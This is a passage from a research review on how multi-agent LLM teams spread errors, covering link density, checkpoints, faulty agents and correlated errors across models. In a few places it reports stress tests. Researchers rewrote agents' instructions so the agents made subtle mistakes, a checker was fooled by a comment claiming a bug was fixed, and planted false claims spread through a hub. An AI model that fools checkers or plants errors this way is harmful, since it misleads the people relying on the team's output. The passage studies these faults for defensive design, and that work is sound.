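The idea that agents can do well with fewer links predates Shen and colleagues. Researchers reported in 2024 that debating agents scored 2% higher on hard maths problems, and the same on easier ones, when each read only its neighbours' answers instead of everyone's. They also read over 40% fewer tokens on average. Since then, the case for sparse debate has rested at least as much on saving tokens as on accuracy.

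*Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of connecting eight GPT-4o-mini agents: full connection, a ring, a ring with a few links moved to distant agents, and random links redrawn every round. The random links gave the highest accuracy at the lowest cost on several tests, but the agents' agreement fluctuated and sometimes got worse over time. The ring with a few distant links was nearly as accurate and reached agreement more steadily.

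A follow-up, *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), fixed the number of sources at two per agent and varied only which two. Eight agents debated for 14 rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy over five tests stayed between 75.7% and 77.1% for all seven ways of choosing sources, from a fixed ring to links learned from practice questions. The researchers repeated the main comparisons with three more models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither the ring nor a method that chose sources according to how much the agents disagreed was clearly better than picking two agents at random on any of the twelve combinations of model and test.

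The number of rounds made a bigger difference, mainly to token use. Stopping the GPT-4o-mini debates after round 3 used about a fifth as many tokens as running all 14 rounds and gave 77.3% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for the full debates. With GPT-5.6 Luna, stopping early raised accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 54.7% to 58.7%.

Rounds and links partly substitute for each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model agents that each read k others in every round and may switch to the team's most common answer. If α is the chance of switching for each peer who gives that answer, the disagreement left after t rounds is roughly

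(initial disagreement) × (1 − α)^(k × t).

With α = 0.2, reading four peers for one round leaves 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the original disagreement, and so does reading two peers for two rounds. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with Qwen2.5-7B agents that each read between 1 and 29 others. On maths problems, settings with the same product of peers and rounds reached levels of agreement within 0.04 to 0.08 of each other, where 1 is complete agreement. The levels matched less closely when there was only one round of discussion. A density that works well for three rounds may therefore be too high for six.

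Their results also suggest why the way agents are linked often matters so little for accuracy. In teams of ten, agents with a wrong answer to a maths problem adopted a correct majority's answer 79% of the time, while agents with a right answer switched to a wrong majority's answer 24% of the time, so contact helped more than it hurt. But agents that only reread their own answer came within three points of the accuracy that debate achieved. If most of the gain comes from looking at the problem again, changing the links can affect only the rest of it.

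*MOC* (2026) varied density and measured performance on programming problems from the HumanEval test. It also varied how many links away an agent's sources could be.

| Reach | Density 0.3 | Density 0.5 | Density 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 82.9% | 84.8% | 84.2% |
| Two links | 86.0% | 85.4% | 84.8% |
| Three links | 85.4% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The middle density was best with a reach of one link, but the sparsest team was best with a reach of two. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each is worth 0.6 points, and the middle density's lead over the densest team in the top row is a single problem. The table is consistent with a shallow peak, but also with density having no effect below 0.7.

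### How far the middle peak generalises

In large groups, the model can matter far more than the network. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from one peer. The models sometimes moved past the peer's view or away from it, whereas classical theories of consensus assume that people move to a point between their own view and their peer's. The models' average confidence also drifted.

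Even a slight drift in confidence builds up. If each round of exchanges adds one percentage point to a group's average confidence in a false claim, a group that starts at 20% is close to certain after 80 rounds, whether the agents are connected in a ring or a mesh. When Dhayalkar used the models' measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 agents, connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the groups' final confidence. With four of the eight models, groups came to believe false claims confidently in every network. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, so stronger models may drift less. But a designer who finds such a drift can't fix it by adding or removing links.

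Passaro and colleagues found a similar pattern for conventions. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won in every network. With GPT-4o, however, "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs when every agent was connected to every other, and "short" won at least 94.5% when each agent had four neighbours. Density can therefore occasionally reverse what a group settles on, though neither outcome was more correct.

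The model also mattered more than the network's layout in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), where agents searched a landscape for its highest point and shared what they found. The standard language-model agent scored 84 to 91 in the final round, and a version with a different starting procedure scored 93 to 97. Differences between networks were small by comparison. However, every agent had three neighbours in all the networks, so the study tested the arrangement of links but not their number.

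The evidence is too limited to support a general rule that moderately sparse networks perform best, although *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI systems, cites Shen and colleagues for that view. The density sweep used one model that is now several generations old, six agents and one multiple-choice test. In the GPT-4o comparison, agents that debated in rounds, each reading all the others, did better than agents connected in a moderately sparse random graph. The best density can also depend on team size. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* found full connection best for three agents and worst for five.

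The mechanism should generalise better than the peak. Links will spread both good and bad answers whatever the model, and the effect of another link on accuracy will depend on which it spreads more. In most of these tests, all the agents worked on the same question, which even an isolated agent could answer, so the first links had little to add. In the six-agent team writing a market report, however, the writer has nothing to work with until the searchers send their findings. For such a team, going from no links to a few should bring a much larger gain than any of these experiments measured, while later links, which mostly let searchers read each other's notes, may add as little as they did here.

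## Can checkpoints do more than changing the number of links?

A checkpoint is a step that verifies an output before passing it on. Checkpoints can often reduce errors further than removing links would, while preserving more of the useful information, because a good checkpoint stops mainly wrong claims and removing a link blocks right ones too. But checkers also make mistakes, and one that directs the other agents can spread its mistakes to the whole team.

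Claim tracking (Xie and colleagues) and triggered merging (Venkatesh and Cui) both improved results without changing the links between agents, much as grid operators can control a link without removing it. Neither study compared teams with and without a central checker.

### Four ways to organise a team

Kim and colleagues made that comparison across 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five designs. One design was a single agent. The others were teams, typically with three workers: isolated agents, a star with a central orchestrator, a full mesh whose agents debate, and a hybrid that adds some links between workers to the star. The researchers gave every design the same tools and task prompts, and matched the total number of reasoning tokens.

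The paper defines error amplification as the extra work that coordination failures cause, and estimates it from the tokens in each run's records. A single agent scores 1.

| Design | Error amplification | Messages per turn | Turns per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 0 | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Isolated agents | 17.2 | 0 | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Star | 4.4 | 0.39 | 27.7 | 46.3% |
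| Hybrid | 5.1 | 0.24 | 44.3 | 45.2% |
| Full mesh | 7.8 | 0.41 | 26.1 | 47.7% |

Across the four teams, listed in order of density, amplification falls and then rises, as large cascades do in the linked sandpiles. A reader could easily take this as evidence that a middle density is best.

Differences in checking explain amplification better than the number of links does. The star, the hybrid and the mesh all exchange about eleven messages per task. The star and the mesh also take a similar number of turns, but their amplification differs by a factor of 1.8. In the star, an orchestrator cross-checks the workers' findings before combining them. The mesh relies on the agents to challenge one another. With isolated agents, the final step joins the outputs without comparing them. The hybrid keeps the orchestrator and adds links between workers, which raises amplification only from 4.4 to 5.1.

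The types of error mostly fit this explanation. Logical contradictions occurred at a rate of 9.1% in the star, 11.5% in the mesh and 16.8% among isolated agents. For omitted context, the rates were 8.3%, 11.2% and 24.1%. Accumulated numerical errors were equally common in the star and the mesh, at 18.3%, and most common in the hybrid, at 26.4%.

The experiment can't settle the question because the number of links and the checking changed together. Separating their effects would require testing a team of isolated agents with a real checker at the end, or a densely linked team with no checking.

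### What an amplification of 17.2 means

Isolated agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, so isolated agents failed 1.18 times as often, not 17 times. Kim and colleagues put this task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3 and present the larger figures as a separate measure. That measure is hard to interpret because it is supposed to capture work caused by coordination failures, but isolated agents score highest on it and have no coordination failures in the breakdown of error types.

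The researchers also gave each design a single amplification value for all six benchmarks, so the measure can't show whether amplification was worse on some tasks than others. In their regression, its direct effect on performance was 0.014 (95% interval -0.047 to 0.074), which is indistinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that spreading errors are harmless, because the regression contains four other coordination measures that are also constant for each design, and five designs are too few to separate their effects.

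The task affected success far more than the ranking on amplification did. On financial analysis, the star raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%, because its workers could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On a planning test set in Minecraft, isolated agents cut success from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%, and the star had a relative loss of 50.3%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. The star assigned recipe research and inventory checks to separate agents, which added messages but no useful information. On command-line tasks, the star lost 19.2% despite having the lowest amplification, while isolated agents, which had the highest, gained 1.7%.

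### The arithmetic of a checkpoint

Suppose n workers each send one finding to a writer. Each finding is wrong with probability e, and a checkpoint in front of the writer catches a share c of the wrong ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − e(1 − c))^n.

The table applies this to the four searchers in the market-report team, with e = 10%.

| Share of errors caught (c) | 0 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
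|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four searchers send findings | 34.4% | 18.5% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Two searchers send findings | 19.0% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% |

Halving the links to the writer reduces the risk by nearly as much as catching half the errors, because each cuts the average number of errors that get through from 0.4 to 0.2. But halving the links also discards half of the correct findings. Catching 80% of errors lowers the risk to 7.8%, below the 10% that would remain if only one searcher sent findings.

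A designer could instead remove links between the searchers, and the writer would still receive all four findings. This prevents only errors that one searcher copies from another. If the 10% error rate consists of mistakes the searchers make on their own, the risk stays at 34.4%.

Better workers can help as much as a better checker, since halving e has the same effect as halving 1 − c. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in a star. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, though only by 2 to 5 tasks out of 100.

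A checkpoint also can't catch errors that arise after it. If the writer makes a mistake of its own 10% of the time, an 80% check on the searchers leaves a 17% risk of an error in the report, and even a perfect check leaves 10%. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) turns this into a rule for when a stronger check is worth its price. The extra cost should be no more than

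(loss from a wrong output) × (1 − g) × μ × (increase in the share caught),

where μ is the chance that the input is wrong and g is the chance that the receiving agent makes a new error anyway. If a wrong report costs $10 and both chances are 10%, a check that catches 80% of wrong inputs is worth up to 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = $0.72.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) uses similar reasoning to derive upper limits on the risk of failure. Without a checking hub, n workers are at most n times as likely to fail as one worker. With a hub that detects a share d of errors, the limit is n(1 − d) times. In one example, three workers each write part of a software change with an error rate of 10%. The chance of a faulty result is 27.1% without a reviewer and 14.3% with one that catches half the errors.

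These limits compare a whole job with one worker's part of it. A single agent that wrote all three parts with the same error rate per part would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the theorem shows a benefit from checking but no penalty for splitting the work. The limit for three workers is 3, but even the star in Kim and colleagues' experiment scored 4.4, which confirms that they measured something different. Banu also warns against treating their figures as values for the theorem.

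### Teams with one faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made hard-to-spot mistakes, or altered its messages directly. The tasks were programming, maths, translation and judging texts, and the agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. On a 100-point scale, hierarchical systems lost an average of 5.5 points, flat systems 10.5 and linear systems 23.7.

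Hierarchy may not be the only reason. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a judge decides, so the judge still hears from a healthy debater when the other is faulty. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only one writing the solution. Huang and colleagues' own explanation is that a higher-level agent sees several versions of the answer.

They also compared a star and a complete graph, each with four GPT-3.5 agents, on maths questions. The star's accuracy fell from 36% to 30% with rewritten instructions and to 28% with altered messages. The complete graph's fell from 28% to 20% and 16%, respectively. This is weak evidence that the star holds up better, because the test had only 50 questions and the star lost three and four correct answers while the complete graph lost four and six.

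The clearest support for checkpoints comes from adding them to a linear system with an analyst, a programmer and a tester. The system solved 76.2% of programming problems when all three agents worked properly.

| Protection | Programmer with rewritten instructions | Programmer with altered messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Agents may challenge what they receive | 70.7% | 72.0% |
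| An inspector reads and corrects every message | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| Both | 75.0% | 73.8% |

Together, the two measures recovered more than 90% of the loss without changing which of the three agents worked together. The permission to challenge alone produced most of that recovery, and it required changing only the agents' instructions.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are old models. Hierarchical systems also lost the least with Llama 3.1 70B and o1-mini, but those models are from 2024 too. Current models probably detect more of other agents' mistakes, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to what to expect today.

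### When the checker is wrong

Checkers are easy to mislead. Huang and colleagues describe a system that spotted a bug in a piece of code but accepted the same code once it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed. Such comments could fool all six systems. Resubmitting a wrong claim can also get it past a checker that judges every submission afresh, because each attempt is another chance to pass.

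A hub that both checks and directs the others creates a larger risk. Suppose four agents each write a chapter, with a 10% chance of an error in each. Without a hub, at least one chapter is wrong 34.4% of the time, and all four are wrong 0.01% of the time. Now add a hub that catches 80% of the agents' errors but also gives all four a shared list of figures, and suppose that the list contains a mistake 5% of the time and that the mistake ends up in every chapter. The chance of any error falls to

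1 − 0.95 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 12.4%.

But the chance that all four chapters are wrong rises to 5%, about 500 times what it was. The hub is therefore a good choice for a team that wants fewer errors on average, unless its main concern is avoiding a wholly wrong report.

The added danger comes from what the hub writes. A checker that can only approve or reject can let an error through or hold up good work, but it can't give everyone the same wrong figure. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that false claims planted at the centre of a star reached every agent. It also fits a test by Huang and colleagues on a maths team that already had one faulty solver. When they also rewrote the critic's instructions, accuracy fell from 16% to 14%, but when they rewrote the planner's instead, it fell to 2%. When they altered messages rather than instructions, the results for the critic and planner differed by only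 one question.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a checker returns no usable verdict. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), an unreadable verdict from a language-model checker counts as no objection, so work continues unchecked. Treating it as an objection would stop the whole team whenever the checker broke down.

A team can avoid this problem by having no hub. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that have no assigned jobs and publish findings for one another to read. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% on a web research test, with or without an eighth agent that failed at every step. But that agent published nothing, so the test doesn't show how the team would cope with plausible but false findings.

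### What extra layers lose

A hierarchy can also protect the agent at the top by leaving out some of the findings from below. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models a tree in which the lowest agents gather findings and each agent above them summarises what it receives. The root agent, at the top, writes the final answer. In the records of a research agent, a search result that arrived alone made it into the agent's next turn 57% of the time. Separate records of multi-agent teams suggest that about one brief in sixteen leads to work that misses the request. Each extra tier therefore keeps about 0.571 × 0.939 ≈ 54% of the findings that would otherwise reach the root.

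In return, the root reads fewer items. With N findings and k tiers, it reads N^(1/k). If each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that the root reads no errors is

(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

The table shows what this gives for 100 findings and ε = 2%.

| Tiers | Items the root reads | Chance that none is wrong | Findings kept, compared with one tier | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
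| 1 | 100 | 13% | 100% | 0.13 |
| 2 | 10 | 82% | 54% | 0.44 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 91% | 29% | 0.26 |

Two tiers work best here, and three would work best with 10,000 findings. This is an interior optimum, but only in the number of tiers, and only for a score that combines findings kept with freedom from error. We can't infer anything about the size of cascades from it.

The model also assumes that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. By the paper's own retention formula, the ten summaries would contain about 26 findings in total. If no agent checked them, the chance that all were right would be 0.98^26 ≈ 59%, not 82%. The second tier would still make errors at the root less likely, but only by dropping findings, and the rest of the claimed benefit would require real checking. Rong He acknowledges that the formula counts any error at the root as total failure,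 although a long report is usually still useful with one wrong fact.

### Delay, tokens and rejected work

A central checker makes the others wait. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the star took nearly four times as many turns per task as a single agent and achieved about a third as much success per token. A hub's context can also fill up. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* points out that adding agents beyond that point can dilute the useful information the hub receives.

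Large jobs are an exception when it comes to token use. Rong He estimates that two tiers deliver more findings than one agent for the same spending once a job involves more than about 400 findings, because a single agent has to keep rereading a growing context.

Checkers also reject good work. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) added a final check to agents that handled customer-service tasks for a shop. The checker used the same model as the agent and read up to eight recent messages. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) but also 16 of 92 right ones (17%), and it added less than one cent to the cost of each task. In a small pilot with airline tasks, it again rejected 61% of wrong results, but also 7 of 17 right ones (41%).

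The retail check blocked about five wrong results for every right one it rejected, largely because most results were wrong. If only 100 of 1,000 results were wrong, the same checker would block about 60 of them and reject about 155 right ones. As agents improve, a check can therefore reject more right results for each wrong one it blocks.

Adding more checks catches more wrong drafts but also rejects more right ones. If a draft must pass three such checks and their mistakes are independent, they catch 94% of wrong drafts but pass only 0.83³ ≈ 57% of right ones. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of passing, so even an agent that always wrote a right draft would need about 1.75 attempts on average. Stopping at the first rejection reduces the number of checks run, but the agent still has to write just as many drafts.

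Some false rejections are avoidable. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check results. In one set of tests, about a third of the 222 programs rejected every result for their task, and these programs caused more than 93% of all false rejections. Running each new program on one result known to be right would expose the ones that reject everything.

Simple rules can replace a language model for some checks. *Signed but Not Safe* uses programs that take microseconds to test whether a decision meets its stated requirements. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that checking citations with a language model costs about a hundred times as much as using rule-based tools. It recommends the language model mainly where many citations are likely to be wrong, or where a person reviews the ones the model flags.

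The timing of a check also limits what it can prevent. Zhang and colleagues note that a rejection at the end of a task can leave earlier refunds and cancellations in place. A check on a refund therefore has to come before the payment.

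## What if the agents fail for the same reason?

Agents can all be wrong without any of them passing an error to another. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several parts fail together because they share something, which for AI agents is usually a model, a prompt or a source document. Removing links between agents doesn't help, because the error didn't spread through those links, and adding links doesn't help much, because no agent has the right answer to send.

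Suppose the brief for the market report asks about electric vehicles without saying whether hybrids count, and all four searchers include them. Every figure is too high, but the figures look well supported because they agree with one another. The searchers would make this mistake even if they never communicated. If they did exchange messages, the result would look like a large cascade, and a team that responded by removing links between agents would get the same error next time.

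### Programs written in isolation

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986, 27 programmers each wrote a version of the same missile-launch program without communicating, and their versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

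*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Five agent systems produced 48 programs that passed an entry test. In a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to use the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

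Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but did little about the shared mistake. One bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of the 387, and any two better programs can outvote it. The remaining failures are consistent with a group of 18 programs that fail on the same 419 or so inputs. A randomly chosen program belongs to that group 37.5% of the time, and at least two of three randomly chosen programs belong to it 31% of the time.

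### The same error for one agent or for all

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that, unlike those programs, exchanged messages. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, to test six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. They ran each workflow on three Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. They changed a concrete fact, such as a name, date or quantity, either in one agent's input or in the shared input, where every agent that read it would see the same error.

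When the error was in the shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points across the six workflows, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The shared error lowered accuracy more in every combination of model and workflow. The largest model was the most accurate on unaltered questions, but it lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow.

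Part of this gap exists because a shared error enters the workflow in more places. But when an error enters in only one place, other agents also have the correct text, which gives them grounds to object.

The workflow still affected how much accuracy fell. With Qwen2.5-14B, a shared error cut the mesh's accuracy from 38% to 8%, while the feedback loop's fell only from 34% to 28%. This doesn't show that dense links caused the mesh's larger drop, because the two workflows also differ in which agents read the shared input and how often they revise an answer.

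### Predicting spread from each agent's response

Yu and colleagues also developed a method, REPA, that predicts how much an error will change the final output:

1. Run each question twice, with and without a planted error.
2. Have a language model score how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for wrong facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant material.
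3. For each agent, estimate how the planted error and other agents' messages change what it reads, then how much of that change appears in what it writes.
4. For a new question, measure only the error at the start. Work through the agents in order, using each one's predicted output to predict the next one's input. Each round of feedback counts as a new step, so the calculation has no loops.

We can calculate how much a single kind of error changes the report by multiplying the effects of the steps along each route, then adding the results for all the routes. Suppose four searchers send notes to a writer. Half of any change in a searcher's source appears in its notes, a change in one searcher's notes changes the writer's input by a quarter as much, and the writer passes on 80% of that change to the report. An error in one searcher's source then changes the report by 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1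 times the size of the error, and the same error in all four sources changes it by 0.4 times that size.

The predicted spread had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread. A direct regression from the planted error to the final output, which skipped the agents in between, reached 0.47. Knowing how each agent responds therefore helps a lot in ranking which errors and placements are worst, but less in predicting the size of the change. The average error in predicting size was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. REPA predicts changes in content, not the chance of a wrong answer. The scoring model's prompt also included a description of the planted error and an instruction to ignore it, which may have made the scores more consistent than they should be.

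A related calculation can help locate a faulty agent by identifying the one whose work got worse by more than its inputs can explain. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% when they looked only at local changes. In another test, they used REPA to choose one agent to receive retrieved evidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 points, and token use rose by 16%.

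### How often do different models make the same mistake?

All the agents in each of those teams used the same model. Mixing models may not prevent shared failures, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for developer and design.

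Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which covered 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They also measured how similar the pair's writing was by testing how well the two models' answers to unrelated prompts compressed together. Shared errors averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

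Current models share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Using models from different companies made little difference. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones.

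In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. The pattern is even stronger in forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

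### How many opinions are six agents worth?

These correlations can be turned into a number of independent opinions. If each agent's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n,

as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives. This is the same variance that a smaller number of independent agents would give, namely

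n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Six agents with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 6 / 3.5 ≈ 1.7 independent agents. Twelve count as only about 1.8, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

| Group | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
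| The same six plus five small open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The effective number is a poor guide to how often all the agents fail at once. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time and no pair is correlated, so the effective number is three. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong 12.5% of the time. But the pairs are also uncorrelated if either exactly one agent or all three are wrong each time, with the four possible combinations equally likely. All three are then wrong 25% of the time. The pairs are uncorrelated again if either none or exactly two are wrong each time, with those four combinations equally likely, and in that case all three are never wrong together.

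A team that worries about total failure should therefore count joint failures directly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) did this for 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have solved those problems. That rate was about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. When 79 science questions listed possible answers, at least one model got each question right. Without the lists, there were ten that no model got right. Agents writing a market report also have no such list, so the result without lists is more relevant to them.

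### What shared errors do to the value of links

Niu and colleagues assumed independent errors when they calculated how much an agent gains from a majority vote with its neighbours. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* uses a simple model of dependence instead: with probability r, all the agents share the same outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise they are independent. The accuracy of the vote is then

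p + (1 − r) × (Q − p),

where p is the accuracy of one agent and Q is the accuracy of the vote with independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes half of the gain from voting. The table applies this to the 32-agent example, with p = 65%.

| Neighbours | Independent errors | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 74.2% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 90.1% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
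| 31 (full mesh) | 95.8% | 89.6% | 80.4% |

At a correlation of just 0.2, even the full mesh misses the 90% target, so the acceptable range of 16 to 24 neighbours disappears. The links help less, but they can still spread one agent's mistakes to others.

Shared errors also limit how rare a wholly wrong report can be. If six isolated agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all six are wrong in one report in a million. With r = 0.5 in the same model, all six are wrong in about one report in 20, and removing links can't bring the risk below that level.

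### When is mixing worth more than rewiring?

Suppose three copies of one model vote. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The formula gives an accuracy of 81.9%. Adding two more copies raises it to 82.8%, while switching to three different, equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 85.8%. Mixing models therefore improves accuracy about four times as much as adding copies, but it stops helping if it lowers the models' average accuracy below about 76%.

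In a similar comparison by Chen, the error correlation was 0.80 among repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 among answers from six different models of similar quality. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three from the best model. But across all 455 trios from a pool of 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in the trio.

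The judges in Hossain and colleagues' study show the same trade-off. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges. On a test where the frontier models were much more accurate, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a safety test where the two groups were about equally accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3%, higher than every other panel tested.

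Bertalanič and Fortuna provide the closest comparison between mixing models and changing how agents communicate. Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral models in a team raised the limit on the effective number of different answers from 1.2 to 1.9 on hard multiple-choice questions, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on maths. But teams of identical Qwen models were about as accurate when agents only reread their own answers as when they debated. On the multiple-choice questions, these agents agreed almost completely before they exchanged a message, so changing how they communicated could make very little difference.

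Mixing models helps less when one agent depends on another's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. When the first agent used another company's model, the figure was still 79%. A bad handoff can make the second agent fail whatever model it uses, so these figures include both shared weaknesses and errors passed from the first agent to the second.

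A team should choose what to vary based on what its agents share. A different model may catch a mistake that comes from training, but it won't correct a false figure in the only document the agents have. One agent needs a separate source to catch that. An ambiguous brief needs to be clarified before the work starts, because agents with different models may all misread it the same way. Changing the prompt style may not be enough either. Hossain and colleagues found in their main test that judges' errors were as strongly correlated across two prompt styles as within one.

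Most of these measurements come from agents that all answered the same question. The four searchers in the market report mostly answer different questions, so one can misread a patent filing without the news searcher making a similar mistake. They are most likely to fail together on what they share, such as the definition of the market, the base year and the currency. Checking these independently could prevent more joint failures than changing how the whole team is connected.

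## How can a team choose the coupling for its own pipeline?

A team can plant known errors in its own pipeline, change one link at a time and compare the damage. With a few hundred runs, it can roughly estimate how readily agents accept errors and how far a typical error spreads. That is too few runs to compare how often very large cascades occur, so the team also needs simulations and monitoring after launch. Anthropic recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work and watching where it performs poorly. For the six-agent market report, the simplest such pattern is probably the star.

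### Put a price on each kind of failure

Before it sees any results, the team should decide which outcome it most wants to avoid. Otherwise it may choose the measure on which its favourite design wins. Suppose it costs $100 to repair the work of each misled agent, but an error that reaches five or six agents costs $20,000 because the client leaves. The table gives invented results for 300 planted errors in each of two designs.

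| Agents affected | Runs with design A | Runs with design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 186 |
| 2 | 60 | 78 |
| 3 | 18 | 30 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average size | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Average cost | $337 | $152 |

Design A has the smaller average cascade but costs more than twice as much, and three of its runs account for 59% of its cost. If the client accepted a late correction, so that every misled agent cost $100, A would be slightly cheaper, at $142.

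Three large cascades in A are also weak evidence against it. If both designs were equally prone to large cascades, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three happened in A.

### Record who reads whose output

The wiring diagram may miss some links, such as a notes folder that all four searchers can open. To find them, the team can log whose output was in each agent's context when that agent wrote during a run. The log should cover files and tools as well as messages, because agents may also communicate through channels that nobody designed.

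Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, logged every agent message, system action and command output with timestamps so that its engineers could replay whole sessions. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that records messages between agents, model calls and tool calls, and can inject faults at any of these points. It stores matching records of runs with and without the fault, but users must compare them by hand.

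### Plant errors at different positions

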